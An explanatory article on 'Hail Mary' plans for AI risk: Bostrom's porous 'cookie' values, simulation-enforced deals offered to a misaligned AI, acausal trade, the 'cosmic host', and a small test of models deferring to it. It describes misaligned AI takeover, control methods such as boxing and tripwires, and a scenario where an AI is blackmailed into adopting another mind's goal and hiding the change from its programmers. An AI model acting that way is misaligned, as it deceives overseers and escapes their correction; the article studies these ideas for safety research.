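# Hail Mary strategies for AI risk: plans that count on aliens, simulators or other outside help, and the charge that they amount to giving up

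## What these strategies are and where they came from

Hail Mary strategies for AI risk are fallbacks in case humanity builds an AI it cannot control. They count on outside help: from alien civilizations, the operators of a computer simulation we may be living in, or luckier versions of humanity elsewhere in a very large universe. In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, hopeful pass that a losing team throws in the last seconds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, applied the phrase to AI in 2014.

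These strategies respond to a scenario in which a laboratory trains a highly capable AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended (a misaligned AI). The system becomes better than people at nearly everything, takes control of the world, and uses the world's resources for its own ends. The stock example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and has no use for people except as a supply of atoms. Most people who worry about this outcome try to prevent it through direct work, meaning technical research on making AI safe and governance (testing, rules, pauses and treaties). A Hail Mary is meant for when direct work has failed or seems about to fail.

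Some critics reject the premise that AI threatens extinction. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios include tens of thousands of words on how an AI could become superintelligent and misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it would kill everyone. Kaveh argues that a machine civilization would have to move huge amounts of material around the globe, which takes a long time however clever the planner. If Kaveh is right, nobody needs a rescue from extinction in the foreseeable future, though people ruled by an AI might still want to be rescued.

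Bostrom uses the phrase for something less desperate than the football play. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the approach a "second-best", a simpler fallback if nobody works out in time how to give an AI the values we really want it to have. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, presented the draft the same way when announcing it. Several later proposals are true long shots.

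### Who would help, and how

The proposed rescuers are aliens, simulators and other versions of ourselves. Aliens might be near enough to pick up a radio signal, or so far away that no signal could ever pass between us. Bostrom relies on AIs built by the distant ones. Simulators would be whoever is running our world as a computer program, if it is one. If the universe contains near-copies of Earth, people on some of them may have made their AI safe and might want to help the copies that failed. These people could also be simulators, since a humanity that succeeded could run simulations of those that failed.

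What people on Earth would do to get the help varies more. Bostrom would give the AI a goal that makes it want to follow the lead of AIs elsewhere. That requires some control over what the AI ends up wanting, though less than teaching it human values would. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) also proposes working on the AI in advance, but by shaping its beliefs. Its scheme, Simulation Theology, would teach AI systems that they live in a simulation whose value lies in humanity. Under this worldview, an AI that harmed people would risk intervention by the simulation's operator, or the end of the simulation and its own existence, without knowing how much harm the operator tolerates. If the scheme worked at all, it would work whether or not any operator existed, which is unusual among these strategies.

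Other writers propose offering the AI a deal instead of trying to change its mind. They publish a promise, which a future AI will presumably read, that someone with the means to do so will reward it for sparing humans. Rolf Nelson made the earliest such offer that Matolcsi (2024) knows of, according to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In Matolcsi's own version, the simulation deal, a successful humanity simulates AI takeovers and gives real planets to the simulated AIs that spare their humans. Turchin (2021) addressed a whole article, *Message to Any Future AI*, to the AI itself. It gives around forty arguments for keeping people alive, and Turchin estimated that publishing it would raise humanity's chance of survival by about one per cent.

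Other plans would use transmitters. *Why not use active SETI to prevent AI Doom* (2023), a forum post, suggests calling for help by radio. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, Miller and avturchin (2025; avturchin is Turchin's forum handle) would warn other civilizations about an AI that might soon be transmitting from Earth, and would also consider listening for alien messages. *Plan E for AI Doom*, where the E stands for extinction, proposes broadcasting a record of who we were and what we cared about, so that someone might one day reconstruct us.

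Some people simply hope that a misaligned AI would spare humanity something. Will Eden suggested in a tweet that a paperclip maximizer might leave us a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this a common confusion and responded with *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Noosphere89's *Logical Decision Theories* (2022) linked to Soares's essay but still asked in its subtitle whether such theories might be "our final failsafe".

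### The ideas the proposals rest on

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003 (Al-Sibai, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, 2025). If advanced civilizations can run programs detailed enough to contain conscious people, and many of them use this power to re-create their own past, then simulated people far outnumber the originals. A person who can't tell which she is should conclude that she is probably simulated. Bostrom left open whether those conditions hold, and concluded that either almost no civilization gets that far, almost none runs such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

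The same counting applies to an AI. If there are ten simulated takeovers for every real one, and the AI cannot tell them apart, it should give odds of ten to one that its own takeover is simulated. The EA Forum defines "anthropic capture", a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to act in ways its simulators will reward.

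Nelson had proposed a version of this in 2007, in a message to the mailing list SL4. In Nelson's story, humanity builds either a friendly AI or a rogue one in 2040. The rogue wants only to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do so. Nelson asks the reader to assume that nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds of getting one AI or the other. To deter the rogue, Nelson suggests making a public promise in 2007. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will ask it to make a copy of the rogue that might have been, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and will run the copy up to the moment when it decides whether to destroy mankind. If the copy attacks, Nelson will shut it down before the calculation finishes. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, it may finish the calculation. The real rogue, having read the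 promise on the internet, cannot be sure that it is not the copy.

Let *b* be such an AI's chance of finishing the calculation if it consumes the Earth, *g* its slightly lower chance if it does not, and *s* the probability it gives to being the copy. Attacking works only if the AI is the real one, so its overall chance of finishing is *b*(1 − *s*) if it attacks and *g* if it spares the Earth. If *b* is 0.999 and *g* is 0.99, sparing the Earth is the better choice once *s* passes about 0.9 per cent.

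Nelson's plan works only on the right kind of AI. A rogue AI that wants to finish a calculation to 400 places can do so almost as surely without the Earth, so it loses little by holding back. A paperclip maximizer would give up a planet's worth of paperclips, and if it doesn't count simulated paperclips as paperclips, nothing inside a simulation can tempt it. Matolcsi's version avoids this problem because the simulators reward the AI with real planets. An AI might also destroy the world before it considered the question, or its makers might have built in the assumption that its world is real. Turchin adds that the rogue may doubt that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could model the rogue well enough. Nelson anticipated some of this with a second promise, to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as though that one had been made in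 2007. Even so, Nelson claimed only a low, non-zero chance of success.

In Nelson's scenario, only one of the two AIs, friendly or rogue, ever exists. Many later writers take both to be real, in different places. Nobody knows how far space extends beyond the part we can see, but if it extends far enough, everything physics allows happens somewhere, including near-copies of Earth. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into parallel branches, each with its own weight, and a humanity that failed in one may have succeeded in another. The physicist Max Tegmark has gone further and suggested that every consistent mathematical structure exists, which is what Soares means by the "Tegmark multiverse". In nearly all these cases, no message can ever pass between the civilizations that succeeded and those that failed.

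Acausal trade is a bargain between agents in that position, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will too. For example, two old friends might have lost touch and live on opposite coasts, each near the grave of the other's mother. Each puts flowers on the nearby grave because she is confident that the other does the same, and would stop if she came to think the other was not that sort of person. They never check, but this is still a real exchange, since each gets something she wants and could not easily do herself. An AI that has taken over in one branch and a humanity that kept control in another could trade in the same way. The AI controls the Earth, the humans have planets to spare, and each could use some of what it holds as the other would wish. Matolcsi regards the simulation deal as basically this trade in a form that is easier to think about.

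Logical decision theories try to explain why an agent should keep its side of a bargain when the other side's conduct is already fixed. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in box A if it expects you to take only that box, and otherwise leaves A empty. Box B always holds a thousand dollars. The contents are fixed before you arrive. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes, since taking B cannot empty A. People who reason this way usually leave with a thousand dollars. A logical decision theorist chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted, including in the predictor's forecast, so she takes only A. Soares calculates that this is the better bet whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. If the predictor would have filled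 A regardless, the same theory says to take both. Soares's case against hoping for mercy starts from this exception, because an AI that reasons this way cooperates only when its own choice affects what it gets.

Philosophers dispute the theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of the version that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward, considers a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you see what is in the boxes before choosing. Taking both then guarantees you a thousand dollars more than taking one. The reviewer considers taking both rational, but grants that people who take one box nearly always end up richer. An AI that agreed would have no reason to honour an acausal bargain, though it might still fear that it was in a simulation.

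Trade also needs goods that matter more to one side than to the other. The literature therefore relies on resource-satiable values, which a small share of the universe can satisfy almost completely. The wish that one's friends and their children should live is resource-satiable because one planet is enough for it, but the wish to fill the cosmos with as much happiness as possible is not. Matolcsi admits to feeling the pull of both wishes but proposes the bargain to serve the first. It would set back the second, because the lucky humans hand over more planets than the unlucky ones keep. The idea appeals because humans need so little compared with what an AI could control. Turchin estimates that an AI in command of a galaxy could spend a millionth of its resources on humanity and so give us the energy of 100,000 stars.

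### Plans and forecasts

People who argue about outside help often confuse treating it as a plan with treating it as a forecast. A plan is something to work on, so it should be judged by how much the work changes the outcome. If outside help is instead a reason to expect that things will go less badly, all that matters is how likely it is.

Whether outside help is likely and whether to seek it are separate questions. Soares allows that a victorious AI might scan human brains and keep the scans, in case it later meets aliens kind enough to buy them. This possibility affects the forecast, but Soares doesn't propose it as a plan, since it means losing everything and "banking on the competence and compassion of aliens". In the 2023 call for help, the author thinks it unlikely that an advanced civilization lives close enough to come, but asks whether sending the message is worth trying anyway.

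Raising the chance of outside help does more good when an AI takeover is more likely. Let *p* be the chance that a misaligned AI takes over and *q* the chance that outside help then saves people's lives, so that the chance of extinction by this route is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* is 50 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, cutting *p* by one point through direct work lowers the risk of extinction by 0.8 points, while raising *q* by one point lowers it by 0.5. If *p* is 95 per cent instead, raising *q* by one point lowers the risk by 0.95 points, which is more than the 0.8 from cutting *p*. So it makes sense that these proposals come mostly from people who expect direct work to fail. The formula does not include how hard it is to change *p* or *q* by a point, which also matters a great deal.

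The formula counts only survival. A rescued humanity that keeps the Earth has still lost the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from here could eventually have reached. Matolcsi therefore warns against complacency and wants people to keep trying to prevent an AI takeover "in the normal way". *Plan E for AI Doom* does not claim that anyone should necessarily switch to working on strategies of this kind.

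### A short history

- 2007: Nelson posts the deterrence proposal to SL4.
- 2012: James Miller, later a co-author of the broadcast proposal, publishes similar ideas in the book *Singularity Rising*, according to Turchin.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives "anthropic capture" its name, and in December Bostrom circulates the Hail Mary paper, which turns from simulators to alien AIs.
- 2021: Turchin collects the earlier attempts to address a future AI in a new version of the *Message*, and describes such messages as the last level of defence, for when every other has failed.
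- 2022: Soares argues that neither decision theory nor simulations will make a misaligned AI spare us.
- 2023: *Why not use active SETI to prevent AI Doom* brings in radio.
- 2024: Matolcsi replies to Soares with the simulation deal, and pledges personal resources to it should humanity come through.
- 2025: Miller and avturchin propose the warning to aliens in November; *Plan E for AI Doom* appears the same year.
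- 2026: *A testable framework for AI alignment* turns the simulation threat into a worldview to instil in AI systems, and in November Kaveh disputes that extinction is a realistic prospect at all.

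## The case for building an AI that defers to other civilizations

Bostrom's Hail Mary starts from the problem that people know how to give an AI some goals, but not the safe ones. A programmer could probably tell an AI to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but a superintelligent AI (one far better than people at nearly everything) with that goal might well take the Earth apart to build computers. A much better goal would be humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. When Bostrom wrote in 2014, nobody was close to knowing how to express CEV in code.

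Bostrom wanted researchers to keep working on ways to encode complicated goals, and also to look for simpler goals that would still lead to a tolerable result, such as following the lead of AIs elsewhere. If enough of those AIs have values close to ours, humanity gets something of value. The alternative Bostrom has in mind is a botched attempt at CEV, which could leave an AI that spends the whole cosmic endowment on paperclips.

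### The earlier designs

In the original version, the AI would try to copy whatever physical structures it believed alien AIs would build. It could not know exactly what those were, so it would have to build something similar, and programmers would have to define "similar". By a crude physical measure, a large man may be more similar to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small man. An AI that used such a measure might build cylinders where the aliens had built people. Programmers would also have to code basic concepts such as space, time and matter.

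In a later version, our AI would obey alien AIs instead of copying them. It would imagine a message appearing in front of an alien AI, describing our AI's situation and asking for the source code of a program to run here. Our AI would work out the likely reply and act on it, without sending anything. Nobody would have to define similarity, and the hard part would fall to the alien AI. If it already knew how to encode values, it could specify a program that carries out humanity's own CEV, or one that carries out its own wishes. Bostrom hoped to improve the odds by pooling the replies of many alien AIs, perhaps keeping the programs they specify in sealed compartments while the programs negotiate a joint proposal. But programmers would first need a way to identify superintelligent agents inside our AI's model of the world and a way to put a question to them. They would also need to define exactly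 what it means to say that an AI "would have" given a certain answer.

A cruder variant omits the hypothetical question. Alien AIs that expected civilizations like ours to exist might build distinctive objects, or "beacons", of a kind they thought our AI would look for in its model of the world. But they would know little about us, so they might be unable to help the particular people alive on Earth. They might also waste enormous resources on beacons if building more gave them more influence.

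### The cookie

Bostrom's new idea in 2014 was to have our AI trade influence over itself. Its makers give it a desire that it cannot satisfy alone but that AIs elsewhere can help satisfy using very few resources. In Bostrom's example, the AI wants at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in each Hubble volume, a region about as large as the part of the universe we can see. It can quickly make the local cookie but depends on AIs it will never meet for the others. It therefore has a motive for acausal trade, and will do some of what those AIs would like because it predicts that they make cookies in return. Bostrom calls such a value porous because, like a sponge, it takes up a lot of space but leaves most of it free for other things.

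Unlike copying, deference gets help to particular people. A kind alien AI doesn't know who lives on Earth, but it can use its influence to get our AI, which does know, to look after them. Bostrom also suggests that giving other civilizations some say might be nice for its own sake, and that they might be more likely to do the same if we did.

The cookie recipe has five requirements:

- A superintelligence must be able to make a cookie cheaply, because the cookie is worthless in itself and its cost comes out of the gains from trade.
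- Programmers on Earth must find the recipe easy to write down.
- Another civilization at our level must find it hard to discover. Such a civilization might make cookies by accident and could not deliver what a superintelligence can.
- Another superintelligence must find it easy to discover, or it will not know what to offer.
- A superintelligence must be unlikely to make cookies as a by-product of something else.

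Bostrom argues that a recipe can be hard for us to guess but easy for a superintelligence, because a superintelligence can make so many guesses. It can list the candidate files and make them all without knowing which one our AI is built to seek. Making a septillion files (10²⁴) would take a trivial share of its resources but would be ruinous for a civilization like ours. The recipe should therefore be a slightly obscure Schelling point, meaning a choice that separate parties arrive at because each expects the others to.

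### What the AI would pay

The AI's overall goal, U, combines the porous value with whatever main goal its makers tried to install. When the score on the main goal is zero or more, the formula is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

U₁ is the score on the main goal, which is CEV if things go well and might be the number of paperclips if they don't. U₂ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the porous value, for example as the share of alien AIs that have made a cookie. The weight γ sets how much cookies matter. If γ = 0.1 and every alien AI made a cookie, the main score would rise by a tenth. The last term, with a tiny ε, makes cookies count even when U₁ is zero.

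The formula uses multiplication because U₂ never exceeds 1. If Bostrom had added U₂ to a count of trillions of paperclips, the AI would have had almost no reason to care about it. Multiplication makes cookies worth a percentage of the total, however large the total is. When U₁ is negative, a larger multiplier would make the score worse, so Bostrom switches to U₁(1 + γ − γU₂) + εU₂. With γ = 0.1, a main score of −100 then counts as −110 if nobody makes cookies and as −100 if everyone does.

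Bostrom wants the extra term, U₂, in case U₁ goes wrong. An ordinary paperclip maximizer might see no point in acausal trade, perhaps because it values only the paperclips it makes itself and dismisses far-fetched ideas about where it is. With U₂ added, it would still have some interest in pleasing other AIs.

Suppose the makers aim for CEV but get a paperclip maximizer with 10¹¹ galaxies in reach, whose score is proportional to the number of galaxies it turns into paperclips. Suppose also that trade would raise the share of alien AIs with a cookie from nothing to 1 per cent. With γ at 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.001. The AI therefore gains as long as it gives up less than about 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, or 10⁸. Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, or 1 per cent, which looks like a slip because it would be right only if γ were 1.

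Bostrom then makes the pessimistic assumptions that alien AIs capture only 1 per cent of the gains from the trade, that only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that within that group those values have only 1 per cent of the decision power. Together these assumptions divide the total by a million. That leaves a thousand of Bostrom's billion galaxies for the benefit of humans, or a hundred of the corrected hundred million.

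The argument still holds after the correction, because a hundred galaxies contain something like ten trillion stars, and everyone alive today lives off one. More importantly, the three factors of 1 per cent are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has evidence about how many alien AIs care about creatures like us, and if none do, the product is zero however many galaxies there are. Bostrom also assumes that the other alien AIs are, on balance, indifferent to humans. Any that wanted to harm us could gain influence in the same way.

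If CEV does load correctly, the formula implies that this insurance would make our AI give up at most one galaxy in eleven, or about 9 per cent, even if every alien AI made a cookie. People with resource-satiable values would hardly notice that loss, but it would be significant for anyone else.

Bostrom extends the idea beyond cookies under the name utility diversification. A cautious designer might blend several sets of starting assumptions about the world so that the AI doesn't assign any important truth a probability of zero, and could blend goals in the same way. If human values are resource-satiable, meaning that limited resources can largely satisfy them, it matters more that the AI gives them some weight than that it gives them all the weight. As long as none of the added goals is evil or hostile to people, the worst result is a future in which human values have somewhat less influence.

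The case is weaker for values that are not resource-satiable, but one object can sometimes serve two goals. Bostrom imagines people who think the world is better the more duck-like things it contains, but who are unsure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Picking one meaning at random gives them an even chance of a worthless universe. If they instead tell the AI to value both, it will probably devise something, likely not a duck, that does both fairly efficiently.

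### Many buyers and many sellers

The scheme gets harder once there are many AIs on each side, and much depends on how our AI counts cookies. If U₂ were the share of Hubble volumes with a cookie in them, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contained a superintelligence, then perfect cooperation from all of them would raise U₂ by only 10⁻²⁰⁰, and our AI would have no reason to bother. Defining U₂ as the share of superintelligences that make a cookie avoids this problem, but then an alien AI can increase its weight by copying itself. Rival AIs might together use up as many resources making copies as the influence was worth.

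Bostrom's remedy is to filter which AIs count. The most important filter admits only AIs that originated independently, meaning no other superintelligence caused them to exist, so copies add nothing. An AI could still gain by stopping other AIs from arising, and ours might have a motive to prevent the ones that would make no cookies. To address this, Bostrom considers excluding every AI that ours could have affected.

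Other filters would try to select kind AIs. Ideally, the filter would be "has human-friendly values", but that looks very hard to program. A structural filter might be easier. For example, if AIs that began as copies of brains tended to be friendlier than AIs produced by artificial evolution (Bostrom's illustration, which he does not claim is true), our AI could count only the cookies made by AIs that began as brains.

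Too many alien AIs would also remove the gains from the trade, because our AI has limited influence to offer. As more alien AIs take part, each one's share shrinks until it is worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie, which leaves no net gain. Bostrom therefore limits the AI's interest to a catchment area, ideally the N closest alien AIs, where "closest" could take account of similarity to our AI as well as distance.

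There may also be many AIs like ours, each hoping that aliens will make its favourite cookie. Aliens will then be making all sorts of cookies anyway, and our AI may find that its favourite already exists and offer nothing in return. If every such AI reasoned this way, there would be very little trade. Bostrom therefore adds an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if its maker made it to trade with our AI in particular. To make this exact, he suggests requiring one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had wanted type K′.

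The clause conflicts with the guessing strategy. An alien AI that makes a septillion kinds of file in the hope that one is right would have made the same files if our AI had wanted a different one, so none of its cookies would pass the test. To pass, the alien AI would need to predict what our AI in particular wants, which is far harder than making many kinds of file.

Bostrom explains why it wouldn't work to use a recipe that only our own kind would know. The cookie could be a file of the human genome, with enough tolerance that any person's genome would do. An AI descended from people very like us could look the recipe up in its own ancestry, and other AIs would have no hope of guessing it. But if the universe is small, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody can make the cookie. If it is large enough to contain others with our DNA, it also contains huge numbers of other species whose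 AIs want cookies based on their own DNA. An alien AI could then make almost any genome file and be confident that some AI somewhere wanted it, so the recipe would no longer single out our relatives.

Bostrom also considers making our AI value things more the earlier someone makes them, so that it would reward older AIs for what they had already built. With an ordinary constant discount rate, such an AI would become fixated on unlikely scenarios in which it or its trading partners existed extraordinarily early.

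### What the plan takes for granted

The plan assumes that people can write down an AI's goals and program them in. Bostrom had in mind a "seed AI", a program that would grow into a superintelligence and whose makers would specify its utility function. Today's developers train large neural networks on text and feedback, and the resulting networks have no line of code that contains U₁ or γ.

Some of the difficulty of 2014 has eased. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, Bostrom says that current systems understand our concepts, but that aligning them is still far from solved. He is gloomier in Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, where he calls the evident difficulty of alignment "an unfortunate vindication".

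This undercuts the case for cookies. In 2014 a file had an advantage over human welfare as a goal because a programmer could define only the file. A current model can understand either from a sentence, and the difficulty is making it care. A developer who could reliably make an AI give a weight of 0.1 to cookies could presumably make it give the same weight to sparing the people on Earth, so the aliens would be unnecessary. A cookie is easier to define precisely, which leaves less for the AI to misunderstand. But no developer can reward an AI in training for cookies that appear outside the visible universe, because nobody would ever see them.

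The plan also depends on the main goal failing while the porous one, U₂, succeeds. That was plausible when U₂ was to be a few lines of simple code alongside an ambitious attempt at CEV. If both goals have to come out of the same training process, a problem that spoils one is likely to spoil the other.

Bostrom responds to doubts about acausal trade by arguing that a good outcome may depend on it working out well anyway, so the Hail Mary may add no new condition. But a humanity that got its AI right and kept to itself would seem not to need trading partners. The plan also needs some of those partners to be friendly, and it is unclear whether alien values would suit us.

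Yudkowsky has raised a different objection, that an AI should not think about distant superintelligences unless its makers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. To predict a hostile superintelligence well, an AI might have to run something close to one inside itself, and that mind might break out. The AI might conclude that such a mind was probably simulating it, and start doing what that mind wanted. It might give in to blackmail from a mind it had only imagined, such as a paperclip maximizer that threatens something terrible unless the AI adopts its goal and hides the change from its programmers. A detailed enough model of an alien civilization might even contain conscious beings, whom the AI could harm. Yudkowsky knew of no task that requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, and would design the first limited AIs not to think about aliens at all.

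Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found the danger of simulating a hostile mind "really unconcerning", and worried that raising crazy-sounding concerns on thin grounds would make people less willing to listen to solid ones. Yudkowsky answered that the danger arises when a powerful AI restrained by its own preferences contains something smaller and unrestrained, but he agreed that explaining this to newcomers would not be a high priority.

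Bostrom's design requires the AI to model alien minds, which Yudkowsky warns against, and it is meant for an AI whose makers don't trust its values. A misaligned superintelligence that has escaped control may think about aliens whatever anyone did, so the warning comes too late for it. The warning matters more during development, while people are still in charge, because a desire for cookies would give even a fairly weak AI a reason to model alien minds.

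### Deference as an obligation

The 2014 paper proposes deferring to other civilizations mainly as a fallback in case people fail to do something better. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) argues that people may have reason to defer even if they succeed. The "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because it would exist if our world is simulated, if the universe is infinite, or if there is a multiverse.

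Members of the host might share norms, either because advanced societies come to want similar things or because each adjusts its conduct to what it expects of the others. Bostrom sees prudential reasons to respect such norms, since the host may treat us according to how we behave. There are moral reasons too. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. Bostrom also doubts that our species, with its troubled history, would be better at finding moral truths than the typical member of the host.

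Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and contributes to the wider community. Cosmic norms might still allow it a share of resources for its own purposes. In the 2014 proposal, the makers choose γ, and with it how much say outsiders get, but in the later draft the choice is not theirs. Bostrom lists possible weightings, such as one vote per civilization or one vote per joule of free energy, and warns against picking the one we find fairest and insisting on it.

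The host might want us to build superintelligence because a superintelligence could work out cosmic norms and act on them, while people know little about those norms and can do little beyond Earth. Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds one. He worries less about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures than about a six-month worldwide ban, which might become permanent.

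The host's interests need not match ours. If misaligned AIs would have varied, competing and resource-hungry goals, the host may prefer that we solve alignment. But if they would nearly all have the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may prefer that we fail. This differs from the 2014 paper, in which outsiders are people's last hope after a failure.

Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024) interprets the draft as a sign that Bostrom was warming to building superintelligence fast. His later argument for building it does not depend on the host. According to Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), Bostrom calculates that superintelligence could raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it carried an extinction risk of up to 97 per cent, because without it they will all die anyway. The calculation leaves out simulations and similar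 hypotheses.

The forum writer ukc10014 has examined the draft most closely. Their 2026 post *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists five assumptions the idea depends on. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some sense we would recognize. Some of them must be able to coordinate across enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 per cent. The coordination assumption looks especially weak where civilizations cannot communicate, since each then has to predict the others, and very different minds may reason in very different ways.

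ukc10014 also tested whether current models would defer to a cosmic host if told to. The test used 30 invented moral dilemmas, with answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's wishes. Models answered them with and without a "constitution", a long statement of principles in the prompt. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the principles came from a simulated parliament of ethical delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for the host. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* gives the results. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, means cooperating with distant agents because they probably reason as you do.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side 18 per cent of the time without a constitution, and 35 per cent with one that gave the host a 90 per cent chance of existing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved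 by three points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved slightly the other way.

Three points is about one dilemma in 30, and most of the tests ran only three times, so only the Gemini result is large enough to mean much. Gemini moved further, by 25 points, when the constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the abstract reasoning about choosing policies that similar agents would share. That constitution also left out a rule putting the prevention of suffering first, which may explain part of the difference. Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded less than its predecessor to the constitution that mentioned the host, but about as much to the abstract one. A prompt is also much weaker than a goal, and a model that takes the host's side in a story about aliens might not do so if it had a hundred billion galaxies to use.

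## The case for a deal enforced by simulations

Bostrom's cookie works only if someone on Earth manages to make an AI want cookies. A deal enforced by simulations doesn't require the AI's makers to do anything. It is meant to make sparing people a good way for an AI to pursue its goals, even if those goals have already turned out wrong.

The deal is a detailed version of anthropic capture, which *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists among the ways to limit what an AI can do. The others include boxing (restricting its contact with the world), stunting (restricting its abilities or information) and tripwires (hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if it crosses a line). Anthropic capture is a slightly odd fit, because an AI that suspects it is in a simulation keeps all its powers and only gains a reason not to use them against people. It is closer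 to an incentive, which works best when the AI knows what the simulators want and what they will give in return. Matolcsi explains both in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

### The offer

Suppose that humanity somewhere builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and goes on to settle a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that humanity then spend a small fraction of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. These simulations need to fool only a young AI that is just smart enough to take over its world. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the simulators could set aside physical planets where life evolves and builds AI under fake stars, while tiny robots keep watch.

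When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators wait to see what it does. To earn the reward, it must make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people, the simulators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

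Suppose a paperclip maximizer takes over the real Earth. It knows of the offer but can't tell whether it is real or in one of the simulations. Sparing people means giving up one planet out of all those it could reach if it is real, but gaining ten if it is in a simulation. It therefore does best to commit to sparing people and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. People on the real Earth survive even though no simulator ever sees them.

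The AI has to bind itself early, while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. As it grows smarter and spreads through space, it will find it harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much, and an AI that knew it was real would have no reason to give up a planet. The rules therefore deny a simulated AI its reward of ten planets if, before binding itself, it builds much smarter successors, starts colonizing space or runs huge computations to test its world. A real AI has to worry that it would lose the reward by investigating. Binding its future self may be hard, since it amounts to solving the alignment problem for its own successors, but Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. It would want to solve that problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

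Matolcsi also offers partial payments:

- Leaving people alone earns ten planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over.
- Improving Earth in ways that the simulators approve of and its inhabitants don't really mind earns ten more.
- Permanently leaving some human population alive and free earns two.
- Killing everyone but running scans of their brains in a virtual world also earns two, provided that the copies have experiences like ours.

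Soares argued that we couldn't tell even a willing AI what we really want, because nobody knows how to specify it. Matolcsi replies that an AI learns during training to predict which actions will win people's approval, and that guessing what the simulators would reward is a harder problem of the same kind. The AI would also only have to leave people to get on with their lives, not design an ideal future.

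### How much the simulators must promise

Matolcsi calls ten planets a made-up number and doesn't give a threshold, but simple algebra supplies one. Let *s* be the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation that pays, *c* the number of planets that sparing Earth costs, and *r* the reward. Sparing Earth loses *c* planets with probability 1 − *s* and gains *r* with probability *s*, so it pays when

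*sr* > (1 − *s*)*c*, or *s* > *c*/(*c* + *r*)

With a cost of one planet and a reward of ten, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

Some philosophers give a higher probability than that to our living in a simulation. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has defended a figure of around 20 per cent. But that covers simulations of every kind, and most might not reward AIs. An AI that agreed with Bostrom would think it 80 per cent likely that it was in the real world, so it would need to give at least an 8 per cent probability to being in a simulation that rewards AIs, or two-fifths of the probability it gives to simulations of any kind.

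The value of *s* depends on how many simulations there are. Let *p* be the share of worlds in which humanity succeeds, and suppose that each of those runs *n* simulations. There are then *pn* simulated takeovers for every 1 − *p* real ones, and putting those odds into the inequality gives

*nr* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

For the deal to work, the total number of planets that a successful civilization promises across all its simulations must exceed the number an AI loses by sparing Earth, multiplied by the ratio of failed worlds to successful ones. Suppose the AI loses one planet. If half of all worlds succeed, the total only has to exceed one planet. If 1 per cent succeed, it has to exceed 99, so ten simulations at ten planets each would be just enough. If one in a million succeeds, it has to be about a million planets, which is still a tiny part of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Critics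 reply that success may be far rarer than that, and that an AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing Earth.

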